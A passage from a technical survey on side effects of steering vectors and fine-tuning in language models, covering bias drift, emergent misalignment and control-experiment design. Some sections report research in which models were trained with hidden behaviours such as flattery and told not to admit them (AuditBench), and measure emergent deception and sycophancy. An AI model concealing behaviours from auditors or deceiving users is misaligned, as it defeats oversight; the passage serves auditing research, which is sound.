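If BBQ accuracy falls by 4 points and the ToxiGen score stays the same, the drift in bias is 2.8 points. The table shows the average drift over the three models, in percentage points. Social behaviours include flattering users and favouring particular brands.

| Purpose of steering | Drift in bias | Drift in social behaviours | Drift in moral judgement | Drift in reasoning |
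|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 2.8 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucinations | 2.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | (target) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Bias drifted less than social behaviours or moral judgement did, but most of the drift was harmful. Harmful changes made up 88% of the total squared change in bias when steering removed refusals and 83% when it reduced hallucinations.

A drift of almost 3 points is about as large as the gain from using the same methods to reduce bias. Even the successful bias vectors closed less than 20% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one, which is less than 3 points for a model that starts at 85%. A developer who removes refusals could therefore undo a typical gain from bias steering without noticing.

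Some of the smaller figures could be due to chance. The models answered at temperature 0, so random sampling adds little, but steering can still flip answers that a model was unsure about. If steering changed 5% of the answers to 1,000 questions with no real effect on accuracy, the expected drift would be about 0.7 points, well below the 2.8 and 2.9 for bias. The reasoning tests had only 448 and 500 questions, so flips in 3% of the answers would produce a drift of about 0.8, the same as bias steering produced in reasoning.

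The averages also hide large differences between models. Removing refusals made Llama much worse on ToxiGen and barely affected Qwen. Steering Gemma and Llama towards fewer contradictions of their source texts caused large swings in BBQ accuracy. In a further experiment, the researchers steered the models towards better moral judgement. Llama's moral judgement improved by as much as 21.2%, but two of the methods also made it more biased on both BBQ and ToxiGen. Developers therefore cannot safely predict a change in bias from the name of the target, even when the target, like moral judgement, sounds likely to reduce bias.

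When the researchers steered Qwen only on prompts that resembled the target, reducing bias on either BBQ or ToxiGen could increase it on the other. This conditional method generally reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias. BBQ questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, so it often steered the model when it should not have.

The table describes fairly mild steering because, by default, the researchers discarded any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, the side effects of steering to remove refusals or reduce hallucinations often more than doubled. Qwen's results also include formatting failures that look like bias, because it gave no valid option in 3.2% of its BBQ answers and the benchmark counts these as wrong.

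The choice of vector was uncertain. For each method, the researchers picked the layer and strength that did best on about 200 BBQ questions. On Qwen, the best settings for the five methods scored between 83.1% and 85.6%, a difference of about five questions, so a different set of validation questions could easily have changed their order.

### Suppressing the wrong outputs

A model's bias score can fall without the model stereotyping any less. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social bias in pretrained (base) models and fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

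To see how a single score could hide this, suppose a model completes 100 sentences about a demographic group.

| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Steering suppresses stereotypes | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Steering suppresses unrelated outputs | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the bias measure excludes unrelated outputs, both kinds of steering lower the stereotyped share from 62.5% to 50%, but in the last row the model produces the same number of stereotypes as before. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem, as counting "unknown" answers does for BBQ.

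Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's activations more anisotropic, meaning they point in similar directions. A steering vector aimed at one behaviour would then overlap with more of the others. Researchers could test this hypothesis by measuring the overlap in the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of one model, then checking whether it predicts which outputs disappear.

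Yu and colleagues found that moral-concept vectors generally lowered MMLU scores less in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, so fine-tuning does not make steering less precise in every respect. This is compatible with less precise steering on bias tests, because a vector can leave exam answers unchanged and still suppress the wrong outputs in a bias test. Since chat models have nearly always been fine-tuned, a successful demonstration on a base model is weak evidence about how the same method would work in a product.

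### Vectors built from BBQ

Developers can also build steering vectors from a bias benchmark, but a better score on that benchmark may not mean less bias elsewhere. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built a vector in Mistral 7B Instruct for each of eight categories of the BBQ bias benchmark. For each category, they used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter, with one letter standing for a less stereotyped answer. The vector was the direction along which the activations in these pairs differed most. They chose the layer and strength by testing accuracy on separate BBQ questions. On average, accuracy peaked at a strength of 1.6 and fell beyond it.

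They compared steering with three alternatives:

- LoRA fine-tuning on the same BBQ data
- a prompt asking for fair and unbiased answers
- Self-Debias, in which the model checks its own candidate answers for bias

They tested all four methods on new BBQ questions and on two other bias benchmarks. CLEAR-Bias uses jailbreak prompts to draw out stereotypes. StereoSet compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated text. The table shows the average change from the untouched model, in points. Positive numbers mean less bias or higher MMLU accuracy.

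| Method | BBQ accuracy | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +12.8 | +8.3 | +1.1 | −3.9 |
| Fine-tuning | +6.2 | +2.2 | +8.8 | −23.4 |
| Fairness prompt | +8.9 | +5.2 | −3.2 | −16.3 |
| Self-Debias | +3.3 | +1.6 | not tested | −9.7 |

Steering improved BBQ accuracy in every category, by between 6.8 points (religion) and 26.8 points (age). With 600 questions per category, even an unpaired comparison has a margin of error of less than 6 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Steering was also the best of the four methods in seven of the eight categories, though it beat the fairness prompt by only half a point, or about three questions, for physical appearance. It was the worst of the four for religion.

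Higher accuracy on BBQ could still come partly from more "unknown" answers. Half of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score about 50%. The steered model averaged 65.0%, up from 52.1%, so it did not always answer "unknown". But a model could also average 65% by getting 95% of ambiguous questions and 35% of disambiguated ones right, which means it would usually answer wrongly even when the text gave the answer. Siddique and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for each category, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from more "unknown" answers.

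The other benchmarks are more informative, and the gains from steering shrink as the test becomes less like BBQ. In a sample CLEAR-Bias question, a heterosexual and a homosexual couple visit a wedding venue, and the model must say which couple made the guests uncomfortable. This is close to a BBQ question with the "unknown" option removed and a jailbreak added. An average gain of 8.3 points over 2,520 questions is well beyond chance, so the vectors did more than teach the model to pick "unknown" on BBQ.

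StereoSet differs more from BBQ because it measures probabilities instead of answers to questions. Its score improved by 4.3 points for gender and 3.0 for race but worsened by 4.1 for religion. The average gain was 1.1 points, but with changes this large in both directions and only one result per condition, that is not good evidence of a general reduction in bias. Rebuilding the vectors from different BBQ questions would show whether the gain recurs.

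Fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern, with its largest gain on StereoSet. The StereoSet score rises both when a model prefers sensible text to unrelated text and when it favours stereotypes less, so reduced bias may not explain all of the gain. The religion vector did badly on both BBQ and StereoSet, which suggests the problem lay in that vector rather than in one of the tests.

Steering lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.9 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 23.4 points to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The fairness prompt alone lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, and a prompt cannot erase knowledge, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had not simply forgotten what it knew. It may have refused questions, hedged or answered in a form that the scoring missed. BBQ questions have three options and MMLU questions have four, so a model trained only on BBQ might also have rarely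 picked the fourth.

The comparison also favoured steering. Siddique and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of each vector but describe only one fine-tuning setup, which ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. Training on BBQ raised BBQ accuracy by only 6.2 points, which also suggests the setup was poor. Joshi and colleagues showed on other tasks that gentler settings can remove most of the forgetting. The 23.4-point loss comes from one training run, so it is not a general estimate for fine-tuning.

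The experiment does not establish whether a vector for one category changes bias in another. In Anthropic's study, a gender feature changed age bias, so a developer who uses an age vector should also check for bias in race, religion and the other categories.

### Discrimination learned from harmless examples

Many developers filter their training data to remove biased examples, but the examples that remain can still make a model discriminate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, 2026) fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as selecting animals for breeding. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about the treatment of men and women, including fairness at work. Another language model rated each response for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they counted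 70 or more as a failure.

They also trained the same models on two other sets of harmless examples. One recommended sharing or keeping data where appropriate, as in research. The other described dangerous acts factually, such as animals jumping from cliffs. The table gives the failure rate on the gender-equality questions.

| Model | Before training | After animal-breeding data | After data-sharing data | After dangerous-acts data |
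|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

Training on animal breeding raised the failure rate by 28 to 48 points, while the other data sets raised it by no more than about 2. The other data sets serve as matched controls because they involved a similar amount of training, so the increase came from the content of the examples rather than from fine-tuning itself. The increase is also much too large, and too consistent across four models, to be variation between training seeds. Differences between the models are less certain, and the 5-point gap between the two Qwen models, for instance, could change with another seed.

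After the animal-breeding training, half of the answers about gender were discriminatory, but general safety tests did not reveal this. The models failed at most 1.8% of the questions in a standard test for emergent misalignment. They failed at most 0.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 3.3% of those in WildJailbreak, two other safety benchmarks.

The failure rates probably overstate the risk from ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the test questions to mirror the structure of the training examples. Rephrasing the questions for the data-sharing models lowered the failure rate but left it well above its level before fine-tuning. Besides artificial data, the researchers used 391 harmless examples from Dolly, an existing set of instructions and answers. In these examples, the model has to choose between options. One asks which vehicles to avoid to rule out a flat tyre. A matching test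 question asks which job applicants to avoid, listing groups such as older, disabled and immigrant applicants. Training on these examples raised the failure rate on such questions more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity between the model's activations for different questions. If a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the layer's output changes by hΔW. Questions with similar activations therefore have similar changes in output. The activations for a question about choosing a ram and one about choosing a manager may be similar enough that the fine-tuned model chooses by sex in both cases.

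Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers measured the average change that training had made to the activations for the training questions. Adding this change to the original model's activations while it read the test questions produced more failures than adding a random vector. In the second, they made the two kinds of question less similar during fine-tuning by subtracting the average activation for the test questions. Failures became much rarer in most settings, but some of that reduction may come from the model learning the training data less well. Its training loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the training answers, fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in normal fine-tuning.

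Adding general safety examples did not reliably prevent the equivalent problem in the data-sharing models, even when they outnumbered the original examples by four to one. Adding 50 examples of good behaviour in the affected area brought the failure rate back to its original level. To use this remedy, developers must know where the problem will appear, which they cannot learn from a data filter that judges each example separately.

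### Whose opinions a model expresses

Besides spreading stereotypes, a model can favour one group's opinions over another's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how this bias depends on the mix of opinions in the training data. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, defined by party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 data sets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points from one data set to the next.

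They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these data. All the models began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through preference training with DPO, reinforcement learning with GRPO, or both, in either order. The researchers measured the result with an agreement score:

agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number for the second group. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group.

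For all three models and all three pairs of groups, the agreement scores were further from 0.5 than the data were. A score of about 0.7 would match data in which 70% of the examples reflect one group's opinions. The difference may be partly because a model gives its most probable answer. If it assigns a probability of 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, it will pick the first every time. But the imbalance also grew when the researchers used the full probabilities, so this is not the whole explanation.

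The effect was weaker on survey questions that the training data did not cover. Scores on those questions still changed with the mixture, but mostly when the first group's share was between 30% and 70%. Learning a group's answers to some questions therefore made the models lean towards that group on others.

The size of the effect depended more on the training method than on the model or demographic attribute. Supervised fine-tuning alone and sequences ending in DPO exaggerated the imbalance most. Sequences ending in GRPO exaggerated it least, especially when DPO came before GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO learns from differences between several sampled answers, and has little to learn from if DPO has already made the model so confident that nearly all its answers agree.

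The training methods that exaggerated an imbalance most did not always make it hardest to correct. The researchers took versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different political leanings and trained them again on new mixtures of political opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on nearly balanced data brought every version back to an even balance. DPO on balanced data left the models near their original leanings, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to become balanced. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could bring certain versions back to an even balance.

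A model's training history also affected how it responded to steering. The researchers applied contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, to models trained in two stages. The flip rate, a measure of how often steering changed a model's answers, was 0.30 for models that were politically balanced after both stages and 0.06 for models that leaned Republican after both. A steering strength that works on one version of a model may therefore have little effect on a version fine-tuned differently.

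These preferences can spread to other models. Liu and colleagues used the trained models as teachers for smaller ones, and the smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings from the training data. That data contained no explicit opinion questions, so a developer who checked it for political opinions would find nothing to remove.

### Reasoning before answering

The same study offers some evidence that reasoning reduces bias. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the opinions in the training data, rather than exaggerating it. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would agree with Democrats about 70% of the time instead of nearly always. This held both for questions that the training data covered and for those it did not.

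Even with reasoning, the models still favoured whichever group supplied more of the data, and a 70% share is far from even.

These results are better evidence about the effects of reasoning at the time of answering than about the effects of training a model to reason. Liu and colleagues trained their models on opinion questions, whereas developers of reasoning models mostly use mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. To test whether that kind of training changes demographic bias, researchers would need to compare a model before and after training, with and without written reasoning each time. Otherwise, they could mistake the benefit of reasoning before it answers for a change in the model's underlying preferences.

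## Control experiments that tie a change to the intervention

A statistically significant difference from the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the intended content of the intervention caused it. If steering a model towards humour lowers its MMLU score by 15 points, the humour could be the cause, or any added vector of the same length might have lowered the score as much. Fine-tuning raises the same question, because training on any data changes the weights. A matched control tests for this by repeating the intervention without the content under study.

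Researchers have to compare the intervention with its control directly. Suppose a steering vector lowers accuracy by 4 points and a random vector lowers it by 2, each with a standard error of 1.5. The two drops differ by only 2 points, which could easily be chance if that difference has a similar standard error. So the content of the steering vector may not have mattered, even though only the first drop is statistically significant.

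### What each control rules out

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Any disturbance of this size would do the same |
| The reversed vector | Pushing the model either way along this direction would do the same |
| Several steering strengths | The result is peculiar to one setting |
| Fine-tuning on matched harmless data | Any training on prompts like these would do the same |
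| Repeated training with new seeds | One training run happened to turn out badly |

A random vector is a fairly weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a random vector hardly overlaps with any direction the model uses and may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control is a vector computed from the same examples as the steering vector, but with the labels for which ones show the behaviour shuffled, and then rescaled to the same length. This vector is built from differences between real activations but has no consistent connection to the behaviour.

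The reversed vector separates two kinds of change. If Δ(α) is the change in a score at strength α, then

directional part = [Δ(α) − Δ(−α)]/2

common part = [Δ(α) + Δ(−α)]/2

The moral-concept vectors of Yu and colleagues lowered the MMLU accuracy of the base version of Mistral-7B by 4.35 points at their highest strength and by 4.65 points when reversed. The part common to both directions is a loss of 4.5 points, and the part that depends on direction is only 0.15, which looks like general disturbance. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the losses were 1.30 and 5.20 points, so the directional part is larger, at 1.95. A vector's content could still matter when the common part is large, because a model could do worse on an exam both when it is much more concise than usual and when it is much wordier.

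Testing the intervention at several strengths guards against drawing a conclusion from one odd result. A real effect should be near zero at very low strengths and change fairly smoothly as strength increases. General damage also grows with strength, so this control cannot replace the comparison with a random vector. Pinto's dose curves show that researchers need to repeat the control in the setting where the model will run.

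The best matched-data control for fine-tuning is a model trained on the same prompts with different answers, using the same number of examples and the same training settings. Both models need to be trained with several seeds, because two runs on identical data can differ by several points, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek-reasoning models did.

### A matrix of side effects

Ong and colleagues applied several of these controls when they measured how steering each of up to 67 behaviours affected all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours included empathy, use of analogies, security-minded coding and strictness in refusing requests. Some of these behaviours can appear only in certain conversations, so the 96 test prompts came from six settings, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests.

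For each behaviour, they first found the widest range of strengths at which the model's text did not degenerate. They then picked five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four responses to every prompt at each strength, about 128,000 responses per model. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

Each prompt therefore had 20 scores for each behaviour. The researchers fitted a straight line through them:

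slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here s is the score of a response, α is the strength that produced it, and ᾱ is the average strength. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one cell of the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To test whether a cell differs from zero, the researchers divided the average slope by its standard error, estimated from how much the slopes varied between prompts.

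Steering strengths ranged equally far in both directions, so the experiment also tested the reversed vector. If a behaviour weakens by the same amount in both directions, the fitted line is flat and the cell is zero. General damage therefore tends to cancel out, but so does any side effect that is the same in both directions. A straight line fitted poorly for 12 to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although allowing a curve improved the fit only a little.

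### Correcting for thousands of tests

The matrix for Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 cells to test, not counting the effects of vectors on their own targets. If steering had no side effects at all, about 172 of them would still pass a 5% significance test. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position i, that satisfies

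p ≤ (i/m) × 0.05

That result and all those before it count as significant. In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 cells passed, which puts the cut-off at about p = 0.016. On average, no more than about 56 of them should be false positives. This limit assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but here they share responses, so repeating the analysis on other prompts is a useful check. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the 100 largest effects in each half had the same sign in the other at least 99% of the time.

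Steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33 to 50% of the tested pairs, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

Random vectors moved scores by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This is strong evidence against the idea that any disturbance of that size would produce the typical side effect. But the control covered six cells with one seed, so it does not show how much the effect varies from one random vector to another.

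Another possible explanation is that the scoring model treats similar behaviours as one, so that a response rated high on initiative automatically rates high on giving examples. Ong and colleagues checked this on unsteered responses. The terse-to-elaborate pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the steering effects, but the strongest pattern in the unsteered scores accounted for no more than 10%, so overlap between the rating instructions cannot explain most of the structure. The ratings themselves are less reliable. When one of the researchers rated responses for 15 important behaviours without seeing the model's scores, agreement reached the preset standard on only four.

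### Predicting side effects before steering

Steering effects were asymmetric in many pairs of behaviours. Of the pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18 to 26% had effects in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

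A measure of similarity between two steering vectors has the same value in either order, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. That helps explain why even the best such measure accounted for at most 23% of the variation in coupling. Similarity to the refusal vector had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a developer cannot treat low similarity as evidence that a vector is safe.

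Ong and colleagues instead built a forecast from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered responses per model. For each behaviour, they trained a probe, a direction r that recognises the behaviour in the model's activations. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations four to five layers above the steering layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

predicted effect = rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

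The matrix carries the steering vector vᵢ forward to the later layer, and the probe then measures how much of behaviour j the vector contains there. The direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that recognises it, so the forecast for i on j may not match the forecast for j on i. This method also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had not used to tune it. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

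Plain cosine similarity was right 66 to 75% of the time, though, and on matched comparisons the difference between it and the new method was indistinguishable from zero. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking a vector's whole set of side effects, where it significantly beat plain cosine similarity in five of six tests. It is poor at finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only 18 to 23% of them, and a list of the behaviours that steering generally affects most did better. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run all the tests. The study did not include accuracy on MMLU, GAIA or BBQ.

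### Matched harmless training in EMERGE

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 harmful datasets, such as incorrect medical advice and insecure code. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control with the same prompts and settings but good answers. The control for the 13th, insecure code, used secure code with different prompts.

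They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and excluded test questions on subjects covered by the training data. To compare behaviours that started at different rates, they divided each increase by the room left for one:

shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 28% is therefore a shift of 0.20. The discrimination test used 400 ambiguous BBQ questions, which the models answered in free text.

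| Behaviour | Harmful answers | Matched harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Average of all eight | 0.233 | −0.023 |

The harmful answers, rather than fine-tuning on these prompts in itself, made the models more discriminatory, even though the training was not about demographic groups. A control is not always neutral, however, and training on good answers made the models less deceptive than they had been. Deception therefore differed by 0.543 between the models trained on harmful answers and those trained on good ones, but the harmful answers raised it by only 0.429 from its starting level. A study should report both comparisons, since the first measures the effect of the answers' content and the second measures the change users would notice.

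Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, which was meant as a control, while no other control shift exceeded 0.090. This control used different prompts from its harmful counterpart, so Domingues and colleagues could not tell whether the prompts or training on code in general had caused the shift. The shift could also have been due to chance, because they trained each model only once on each dataset. The averages over 104 pairs of models are much more reliable than the result for any single pair.

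A model that has lost ability can appear to misbehave. It may seem to hallucinate because it has forgotten a fact, or pick a stereotyped answer because it can no longer understand a passage. EMERGE therefore scores behaviour only in coherent responses, tracks refusals separately, and tests general ability on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following. If ability falls by more than 5 points while misbehaviour rises, EMERGE attaches a warning to the result.

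Ministral-3-14B, which triggered the warning, had the largest average shift in behaviour (0.565) but also lost 6.7 points of ability, so part of the shift may reflect damage to the model. Across all the models, lost ability explained little of the shift in discrimination (correlation −0.04), and harmful training lowered ability by only 1.4 points on average.

An absence of side effects also needs a check. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001, but its design is unusual, and the LoRA training changed the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the intervention may have been weaker on this model. Measuring the behaviour that the training was meant to produce helps to distinguish a model that resists emergent misalignment from one that has barely changed.

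Faults in an evaluation can create apparent side effects too. In one EMERGE test, the user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The grading model at first received only this challenge and the response, and it could rate a sensible one-letter reply as incoherent. Adding the original question and answer raised the coherence scores. Without this fix, an intervention that only shortened replies could have seemed to make the model incoherent. Reading a sample of the responses behind any surprising change is an easy way to catch such faults.

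### Searching for side effects nobody expected

A fixed set of benchmarks can reveal only the changes that someone thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the search for others:

1. The original and altered models answer the same prompts, which the researchers have grouped by topic.
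2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference.
3. Another language model receives that description and new answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and scores how well each answer fits.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of proposed differences.

The third step needs new answers because any two sets of 20 answers differ in some way by chance, and a description written to fit that difference would pass a test on the same answers.

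To check that the method works, the researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants power. They ran the search four times for each of 36 personas. Every search found the persona from prompts about other subjects, and on average 65% of those prompt groups revealed it.

One real intervention they examined made ten edits to Llama 3 8B, using a method that rewrites individual facts in a model's weights. The edited model's answers to yes-or-no personality questions barely changed. The search found that the model often drifted into politics involving Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the content of the edits probably caused the drift. But the search did not include a matched control. Ten edits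 about chemistry, for example, would show whether the model's other changes, such as a greater willingness to justify harm, came from these particular facts or from editing in general.

The search can also find very few differences. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences on personality prompts passed the test. On prompts about real people and other named subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, mostly because the model left blanks or gave vaguer and less accurate answers, and these differences were small. The researchers used more test answers for this model than for the others, so a weaker test cannot explain why so few differences passed.

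A difference that passes the test helps to tell the models apart, but its description often contains several claims, and the test does not check each one. Pope and colleagues recommend using the results to choose follow-up tests, which could include the controls that the search lacks.

If a search finds no side effects, that is only weak evidence that there are none. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Ordinary side effects may be easier to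 find, since nobody has trained the model to hide them, but an automated search could still miss many.

### Replaying an agent from the same step

Two runs of the same agent soon diverge, so comparing a steered run with an unsteered one mixes the effect of steering with other differences between the runs. A replay design removes the differences that arose before the intervention by restoring the agent and its environment to a saved step, then continuing once with the intervention and once without it.

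Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, used replays to study corrective messages, such as a critique or advice, added to the agent's context. They did not use steering vectors. They replayed 1,864 runs by two open models on three sets of tasks, intervened at every step except the last, and followed each of the roughly 82,000 resulting continuations to the end.

The researchers restarted the agent from the same steps both with and without a message, because comparing runs that received a message with the original runs is not enough to isolate its effect. An agent that failed the first time may succeed by luck on a second attempt, and one that succeeded can only do as well or worse. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from a system the researchers trained to choose when to send advice. AppWorld tests the use of simulated apps, and ALFWorld consists of household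 tasks in a text environment.

| Tasks and model | Gain over the original runs | Gain over replays with no message |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 25.9 | 17.3 |

For Gemma on ALFWorld, more than half of the apparent gain came from retrying the task. The agents ran at temperature 0, so the empty replay is needed as a control even at that setting.

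The same design would suit steering vectors. A researcher could restore an agent to its state just before a tool call, then continue the run several times with the steering vector, several times with a random vector and several times with neither. This would show whether steering disrupts the choice of tool, the wording of the command or the use of the result. Measuring the total side effect would still require full runs, because an agent steered from the start might never reach that step.

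### A worked design for one steering vector

Suppose a developer wants to use a steering vector to make an open model of about 8 billion parameters friendlier, and needs to know whether the vector harms the model's knowledge, tool use or fairness. The developer chooses the layer and strength using prompts outside the main test, in both chat and the agent scaffold, then keeps them unchanged for the main test. That test uses 2,000 MMLU questions with written reasoning, the 103 text-only questions in GAIA's validation set, and 4,000 BBQ questions, half of them ambiguous.

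| Condition | Runs on MMLU and BBQ | Runs on GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 | 11 |
| Friendliness vector | 2 | 11 |
| Reversed vector | 2 | 11 |
| 11 random vectors of equal length | 1 each | 1 each |
| Friendliness vector at half strength | 1 | 4 |
| Two vectors rebuilt from other examples | 1 each | 4 each |

Using 11 random vectors once each is better than using one vector 11 times, because it shows how much the effect varies from one random vector to another. On GAIA, the developer alternates between conditions on the same days and uses saved copies of web pages.

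Before starting, the developer writes down four main measures: MMLU accuracy, GAIA success rate, BBQ accuracy when the text gives the answer, and the BBQ bias score when it does not. The developer also records the largest acceptable change in each, for example 2 points on MMLU and 5 on GAIA. All other measures, including tool calls, response length, "unknown" answers and scores for single subjects, help explain the results.

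With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by four, to 1.25%, which keeps the overall risk below 5%. It suits cases where a developer uses a few measures to decide whether to release a model. With the run-to-run variation that Zhu and colleagues found on GAIA, the correction raises the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point change from 8 to 11 per condition. For the 57 MMLU subjects and 11 BBQ categories, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more suitable because it misses fewer real changes, and the developer can retest any it flags.

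For each measure, the developer first compares the model steered with the friendliness vector to the unsteered model. Only if that difference is significant at the 1.25% threshold does the developer compare the friendliness vector with the random vectors, using the same threshold. The plan also requires checking that the model became friendlier. The table shows how to interpret a fall in a score such as MMLU accuracy.

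| Friendliness vector | Reversed vector | Random vectors | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady or rises | Steady | Moving towards friendliness, or something bound up with it, lowers the score |
| Falls | Falls | Fall about as much | The strength is too high for almost any vector |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The model is sensitive to movement either way along this direction |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Any loss is small, if the confidence interval excludes the largest acceptable one |

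If a friendliness vector lowers a model's score, a developer can compare it with random vectors. If two of 11 random vectors do as much harm as the friendliness vector, the evidence that friendliness matters is weak, even if the average random vector does little harm. Random vectors cannot show whether the examples used to build the friendliness vector also differed in something else, such as length or vagueness. To test that, the developer would need to rebuild the vector from new example pairs that match in length and detail but differ in tone. If the rebuilt vectors do not lower the score, the original drop probably came from one of those other differences.

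Comparing the four measures can help explain a change in any one of them. If GAIA falls while MMLU holds steady, the tool-call records show whether the agent stopped searching, wrote invalid commands or misused what it found, and replaying the run from those steps can test the suspected cause. If the BBQ bias score moves towards zero while accuracy falls on questions whose answers are in the text, the model has probably begun to say "unknown" too often. If all the scores fall and many answers are unreadable, the developer should lower the intervention's strength and repeat the test on new questions before drawing conclusions about friendliness.

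## Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared, and ways to reduce side effects

A developer who finds that a friendliness vector lowers a model's exam scores can weaken the vector or look for another way to make the model friendlier. A method may have few side effects only because it barely changes the target behaviour, so a fair comparison measures the side effects of each method when all of them change that behaviour by the same amount.

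### Trade-off curves

To compare methods' side effects at the same change in the target behaviour, a researcher runs each method at several strengths and plots the side effects against that change. Joining the points for each method gives its trade-off curve.

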